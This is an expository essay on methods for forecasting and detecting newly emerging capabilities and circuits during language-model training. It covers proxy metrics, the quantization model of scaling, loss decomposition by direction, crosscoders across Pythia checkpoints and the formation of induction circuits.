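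### Forecasting methods in 2026

Researchers still use both fine measurement and fine-tuning. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) covers the work of Hu and colleagues and of Snell and colleagues, along with a newer forecasting method called rBridge. rBridge tests a small model on a much stronger model's written reasoning about the task, giving some parts of that text more weight than others. This could help predict whether a cheap model will catch up with an existing one. It would be less useful for a capability that no model has yet, because there would be no successful reasoning to test the small model on.

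*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that forecasts of performance on particular tasks remain noisier and less reliable than forecasts of the loss. One reason is that developers train models further after the main training run, so two models with similar compute can end up with very different abilities. The paper therefore estimates the upper range of what models achieve with a given amount of compute. This estimate is sensible for a cautious developer to use, but it is based on existing models, so it leaves out any ability that none of them has.

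### The component nobody listed

In principle, a forecaster who knew all the skills that a complex capability needs could predict it by measuring each skill separately and multiplying the results. Anwar and colleagues describe 2023 work on such capabilities by Arora and Goyal and by Okawa and colleagues. Even if each skill improves smoothly, the capability can appear suddenly, for the same reason that the five-step task did. But Anwar and colleagues think we are unlikely to have an accurate list of the skills needed for several capabilities of interest.

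Suppose a capability needs five components, but the forecaster knows of only four. Each of the four works 90 per cent of the time, so the forecaster expects a success rate of 66 per cent. The fifth is a circuit that hasn't formed, and without it the model succeeds at that part only 5 per cent of the time, so the actual success rate is about 3 per cent. If the circuit forms and reaches 90 per cent, the success rate rises to 59 per cent. The rise is the same as in the five-step example, but here one component changed abruptly, and smoother scoring of the other four would have given no sign of it.

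The gap between 66 and 3 per cent is still useful. Correlated errors in the four known skills would normally make the combined score higher than the product, so a score far below it suggests something is missing from the list. The gap doesn't show what is missing or when it will form. Anwar and colleagues noted in 2024 that although researchers had found cases where one skill helps a model learn another, nobody had tried to map these dependencies on a large scale.

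Fine-tuning might reveal the missing component without anyone naming it, if the examples are enough to teach it. But Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a phase change or only brings out an ability the model already has, and they expect fine-tuning to be less effective for tasks that combine many skills. If the unlisted circuit depends on another that the weak model also lacks, fine-tuning has to build both. The smallest useful sets in their experiments had a few hundred examples, which may be too few to build both circuits. The fine-tuned model would then fail in the same way as a model that was never going to acquire the capability.

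## What can be found when neither capability nor circuit is known?

Repeated sampling and fine-tuning both need a test of the capability. Nobody has written tests for most of what a large model will learn next, because nobody knows what it will be. The developer still has the loss on every token and the network's internal state at each checkpoint. Whether these can reveal new abilities one at a time depends on whether a large model improves through many separate changes or one gradual process.

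### A smooth curve made of small jumps

In 2022 Nanda conjectured that every circuit forms in a phase change, and that a large model's loss falls smoothly because it is the sum of many small phase changes at different times. His evidence came mostly from toy tasks. When he extended the addition task from five digits to fifteen, the network went through 16 phase changes, one for each digit of the answer. In another task, the network had to find the only number in a list that was 10 or more. It learned a separate rule for each of the ten possible answers, each with its own phase change. These phase changes came at about the same time, so the total loss looked less bumpy than in addition.

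Nanda called the extension to large models speculative. He also noted that many circuits might contribute to a capability such as deception, which could then develop gradually even if each circuit formed suddenly.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned a similar idea into a mathematical model. They assume that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or an algorithm, and a network either has it or doesn't. Networks learn the most useful quanta first, and usefulness follows a power law, so that the *k*th quantum helps with a share of predictions

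$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive constant. If every quantum lowers the loss equally on the predictions it helps with, then after *n* quanta the loss is above its lowest possible value by an amount proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. This is a smooth power law of the kind that researchers observe when they train larger models on more data.

To check that training can work this way, Michaud and colleagues combined 500 sparse parity puzzles in one dataset. Each example had a marker that identified the puzzle, followed by 100 bits, three of which determined the answer. Some puzzles were much more common than others, with α set to 0.4. Small networks learned each puzzle in its own phase change while the average loss fell smoothly. The frequencies of the puzzles explain why:

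| Puzzle, by frequency | Share of examples | Most it can lower the average loss | Predicted time to learn, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 35% | 0.24 nats | 1 |
| 10th | 1.4% | 0.0095 nats | 25 |
| 100th | 0.05% | 0.0004 nats | 630 |
| 500th | 0.006% | 0.00004 nats | 6,000 |

The last column uses their assumption that a quantum useful half as often takes twice as long to learn. Someone watching the average loss would easily notice the network learning the first puzzle but would almost certainly miss it learning the 500th, even though accuracy on that puzzle also jumps.

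Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast a capability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text, but this requires naming the capability. Otherwise, the model predicts only how many quanta to expect. In the puzzle dataset, doubling the training time should increase the number of quanta learned by about 64 per cent, but a developer can't tell from this whether any of the new ones matter.

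Dependent circuits cause a further problem, because the model treats quanta as independent. Suppose skill A helps with one prediction in 10,000 and skill B with one in 1,000. Based on frequency alone, the model would forecast that B is learned in a tenth of the time A takes. If B can't work without A, B will take at least ten times as long as forecast. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that arranging quanta in a graph of dependencies might make more sense. According to *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), work based on the model has left those dependencies largely unexplored.

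### Evidence from real text

Real language models fit the picture less neatly than the puzzles do. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the loss dropped at one size, but more often it fell at several. They suggest that several quanta help to predict such tokens. But a gradual process without quanta would produce similar curves, and they say it might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one model of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

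*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) looks at single tokens within training runs and releases a million loss curves. It shows five tokens from each of ten training intervals. In all 50 examples, the loss falls from one level to a lower one over a limited stretch of training, and the timing of the drop varies widely. The paper concludes that the smooth total loss consists of such drops. However, the researchers chose examples with a strong signal, so the examples can't show how common these drops are. A token's loss can also fall quickly because several circuits improved together.

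There is good evidence that smooth averages hide some abrupt changes, but much less evidence that all learning consists of such changes. Averages can also hide abrupt gains between models. Epoch AI's index of overall capability rose steadily in 2026, while the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of tasks that people can solve, rose from 0.50 per cent in March to 62.7 per cent in September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Those scores come from different models, so they are not evidence about circuits.

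### Grouping examples that improve together

If one new circuit helps with many examples, the losses on those examples should fall at the same time. A researcher could therefore look for groups of examples with similar loss curves and work out afterwards what the examples in each group have in common.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, found that tracking the loss on individual examples isn't always enough to show when a model learns a skill, because one example may need several skills. For example, the tens digit of 247 + 135 is 4 + 3 plus the 1 carried from 7 + 5. The model may learn to add the digits before or after it learns to carry, so the loss on that digit reflects both skills.

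Their solution was to split each example's loss by direction as well. A network's weights can move in as many independent directions as there are weights. At intervals during training, Kangaslahti and colleagues found the direction in which the loss curved most sharply and added it to a list, leaving out anything the earlier directions already covered. For each example *x* and direction *b*, they then estimated how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along *b*:

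$$\Delta L_b(x)\approx \left(b\cdot\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\right)\left(b\cdot(\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t)\right)$$

The first factor is the slope of the example's loss in that direction, and the second is how far training moved the weights along it. The calculation also includes a small correction for curvature. Summing these changes over training gives a separate loss curve for each example and direction. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

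One test of the method used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but didn't isolate carrying. Even in the best group, only 51 per cent of the tokens needed a carry. When the loss was split by direction, the best group was 97 per cent carries and contained about three quarters of the carry tokens that the algorithm had assigned to a group.

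The method found the skill of carrying without being given any information about it. The 97 per cent figure somewhat overstates its success, though, because it comes from the best of many groups, which the researchers picked out using labels for carrying. They also chose the directions and clustering settings that worked best on this task. Splitting the loss along randomly chosen directions still produced a group that was 90 per cent carries, so much of the improvement didn't depend on which directions were used.

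Kangaslahti and colleagues also counted the groups whose curves had their sharpest change after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. This was true of 36 per cent of groups with their chosen directions, 3 per cent with random directions and none with the ordinary loss curves. Every curve has a sharpest change somewhere, so the count doesn't show how abrupt these changes were. A drop along one direction may also be too small to matter, or movement along other directions may cancel it, so only a test of the model's behaviour could establish that it had gained an ability.

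The experiment on English text used a three-layer model with 40 million parameters. Of the 26 directions examined, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The labels were based on parts of speech, which suits grammar but would probably miss an ability such as planning, even if the algorithm had grouped the right examples.

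The published method needs a completed training run, because it discards directions that didn't lower the loss by the end and compares curves from the whole of training. A developer could adapt it to use only the checkpoints saved so far. The adapted method would detect a new skill once a group of examples had begun to improve, possibly before anyone noticed the skill in the model's outputs. Examples that need a circuit which hasn't started to form would have flat curves, so the algorithm would have no basis for grouping them. Kangaslahti and colleagues also expect difficulties with large models, where the sharpest directions take a lot of computation to find and developers may be unable to save checkpoints often enough.

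Michaud and colleagues had earlier tried grouping a single checkpoint's predictions by how each one's loss would change with every weight, on the theory that predictions with similar gradients used the same mechanism. One group consisted of predictions that continued a numerical sequence. They applied the method to 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model already predicted confidently, so they could find only skills the model already had.

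### Following features between checkpoints

Researchers can also look for new structure in the network's activations without using the loss. They do this with a sparse dictionary, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few items in a long list. These items, called features, are directions in the vector space, and many respond to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. A new feature can be a sign that some circuit has begun to compute it, though the feature is not itself a circuit.

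If researchers trained a separate dictionary for each checkpoint, they would have to work out which feature in one corresponded to which in the next. A crosscoder avoids this by fitting one list of features to many checkpoints. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Their crosscoder reads the activations $a^\theta(x)$ that every checkpoint θ produces for a token *x* and calculates a single set of feature strengths:

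$$f(x)=\sigma\left(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a^\theta(x)+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from the same *f*(*x*), using a separate set of directions for each checkpoint. Its training penalises long directions, so a feature's direction has almost no length at checkpoints where the feature isn't needed. Its length across checkpoints therefore tracks the feature's growth. As a check, Ge and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect the same features at each checkpoint. The classifiers generally made fewer errors where the crosscoder's directions were longer.

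Some features were present in the untrained network. They weakened suddenly at about step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. Some grew gradually and some abruptly, which is evidence against the strongest version of Nanda's conjecture, although a feature and a circuit needn't grow in the same way. Ge and colleagues also found that the loss fell rapidly before step 1,000 as the model's predictions came to closely match the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, while few new features formed. They infer that the model learns coarse statistics before it builds most of its features.

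More complex features tended to peak later, but complexity only weakly predicts when a feature will peak. A language model rated 100 features for complexity, and the ratings correlated with peak time at 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation.

The crosscoder can also connect features to a task, but researchers have to choose the task first. In "The teachers near the desk are", the verb has to agree with "teachers", not "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared before features for phrases such as "near the desk", and both helped the model produce the right verb. For this and two other tasks, keeping a few tens of features was enough to restore performance, and removing a few tens was enough to disrupt it.

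In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used ordinary sparse dictionaries and reported that features in several subject areas emerge at clear thresholds in training time and in model size. If some features appear only above a certain size, studying smaller models won't reveal them.

### Could the features give a warning?

Ge and colleagues' crosscoder computes each feature strength from all 32 checkpoints. Later checkpoints therefore help identify the features it traces back to faint beginnings, so a developer at step 1,000 couldn't have produced the same curves. The developer could train a crosscoder on the checkpoints saved so far, but it would include only features that had already begun to form.

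A dictionary fitted early in the run might also stop working. Ge and colleagues found that most features turned sharply around step 1,000, until they were almost at right angles to their earlier directions, and changed more slowly afterwards. Someone who fitted a dictionary to the first few hundred steps would have lost track of most features just as new ones began to appear.

Comparing only a few checkpoints takes less compute than one might expect. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that training a crosscoder on two checkpoints took about six hours on one A100, and about twice as long for three. A developer could therefore compare the latest checkpoint with an earlier one while training continues, at least for models of the size studied there. Ge and colleagues say that memory and compute requirements grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, and they mention a version that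 runs during training as possible future work. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) has since extended the general approach to another model family, fitting dictionaries across checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B as well as Pythia.

The induction circuit shows how late such a comparison could be. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, Ge and colleagues found that features recording the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and most induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The features arose in the expected order, but later than the attention heads did in smaller Pythia models. There, Howe could already measure a previous-token head at step 512, and induction had formed by step 1,000. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, because Aoyama and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on when induction heads form.

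The features may instead represent particular uses of the circuit that developed later. Ge and colleagues also searched for them in only one middle layer, but previous-token heads often form in early layers. A developer watching that layer for previous-token features would probably have noticed them only after induction appeared.

### From one circuit to the next

A developer who had no advance warning of the first circuit might still benefit from identifying it quickly, since they could then ask what it makes possible and start testing for that. This stepwise strategy seems well suited to strict dependence, because a dependent circuit barely grows until the earlier one is nearly complete.

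Whether there is time to analyse the model before the later circuit forms depends on the capability. In Howe's measurements of Pythia, the checkpoints that first showed the previous-token head and induction were about a billion tokens apart, or a third of one per cent of training. In a 100-day run, that would be about eight hours. Training a two-checkpoint crosscoder would take most of that time, and someone would still have to interpret its output. The two-step reasoning circuit that Wang and colleagues studied left far more time, because the second step could take many times as long to form as the first.

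Identifying the earlier circuit is also easier than working out its consequences. Suppose someone in 2018 had discovered that a transformer could record, at each position, which token came before. They might reasonably have expected the model to predict common word pairs better. To foresee induction, they would have had to imagine a second head that searched these records for the current token and copied the token at the matching position.

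Searching every possible combination of features isn't practical. One of Ge and colleagues' crosscoders had 98,304 features, which form about 4.8 billion pairs, and a useful circuit may combine more than two. Based on the quantization model, a developer could start with combinations that would often help predict the training text. But estimating how often a combination would help requires knowing what it computes, so this approach can only rank ideas that researchers already have.

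### Maps of what depends on what

A map of the skills that usually build on one another could narrow the search. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes Skill-It, a 2023 method by Chen and colleagues that uses dependencies between skills to choose a mixture of training data. When a model has just learned one skill, a forecaster could use the same dependencies to find the skills that build on it and test those next.

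These maps start from skills that researchers define through the data. They might reveal an unexpected dependency between two of those skills, but they can't include a skill that nobody has defined.

Language models do learn some things in a regular order. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* also cites work in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* cites work in which models learned the statistics of short token sequences before those of longer ones. Either order could arise even if the later skill did not strictly depend on the earlier one. For example, short sequences recur more often than long ones, so models would learn them first because of frequency alone.

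Existing knowledge also seems to affect how easily a model learns more. Kendiukhov describes research in which models given further training formed circuits for new facts more efficiently when those facts related to something the models had already learned. The circuits were rough and unstable at first, then settled into a fixed arrangement. This dependence is weaker than that of induction on a previous-token head, because a model can still learn an unrelated fact less efficiently.

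A map from small models is useful only if the order holds in larger ones, and some of it does. Ge and colleagues saw the same two stages, coarse statistics and then most features, at both model sizes. Howe found that previous-token heads appeared before induction in Pythia and two generations of OLMo. But the order can also change between runs of the same small network, as it did for the digits in Nanda's addition task.

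The dates when skills appear transfer less well from small models to larger ones than the order does, as Dong's results for inferring a labelling rule show. The smallest Pythia model never learned to infer such a rule, so a map made from that model would have left the ability out. A small-model map is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than when to test it, and a skill's absence from the map is weak evidence that a larger model won't acquire it.

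### Obstacles in a large training run

The forecasts in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* worked under conditions that Howe admits don't exist when training the most capable models. Developers don't know the precursors of most capabilities of concern, and they train only one copy of each model, so they can't compare otherwise identical runs to learn how much emergence dates vary.

Developers also don't have runs in which the capability can't appear, like Howe's runs without repetition. Howe argues that developers could in principle create such blocked runs at any scale, and considers a library of them the easiest idea from the work to put into practice. That seems reasonable for a named capability in small models, although removing every repeated phrase from ordinary text would change much else that the model learns. But developers can't know what to remove if they don't know what the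 capability is. They could still count how often a general warning signal went off in runs where no known ability appeared, but couldn't tell whether those were false alarms or signs of abilities that the tests had missed.

Changes to the training recipe are a further obstacle. Howe's remedy is to recheck the monitor after any change that could affect how quickly capabilities appear. But if nobody has seen a capability, there is no known date of appearance to check the monitor against. The developer could confirm only that the monitor still detects circuits that researchers already understand, and the next circuit might behave differently.

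Capabilities can also decline after they appear. Howe found that the 70-million-parameter Pythia model partly lost induction late in training, when its induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36. Anyone following the stepwise strategy would have to keep measuring the circuits already found, because a dependent circuit might lose a part it needed.
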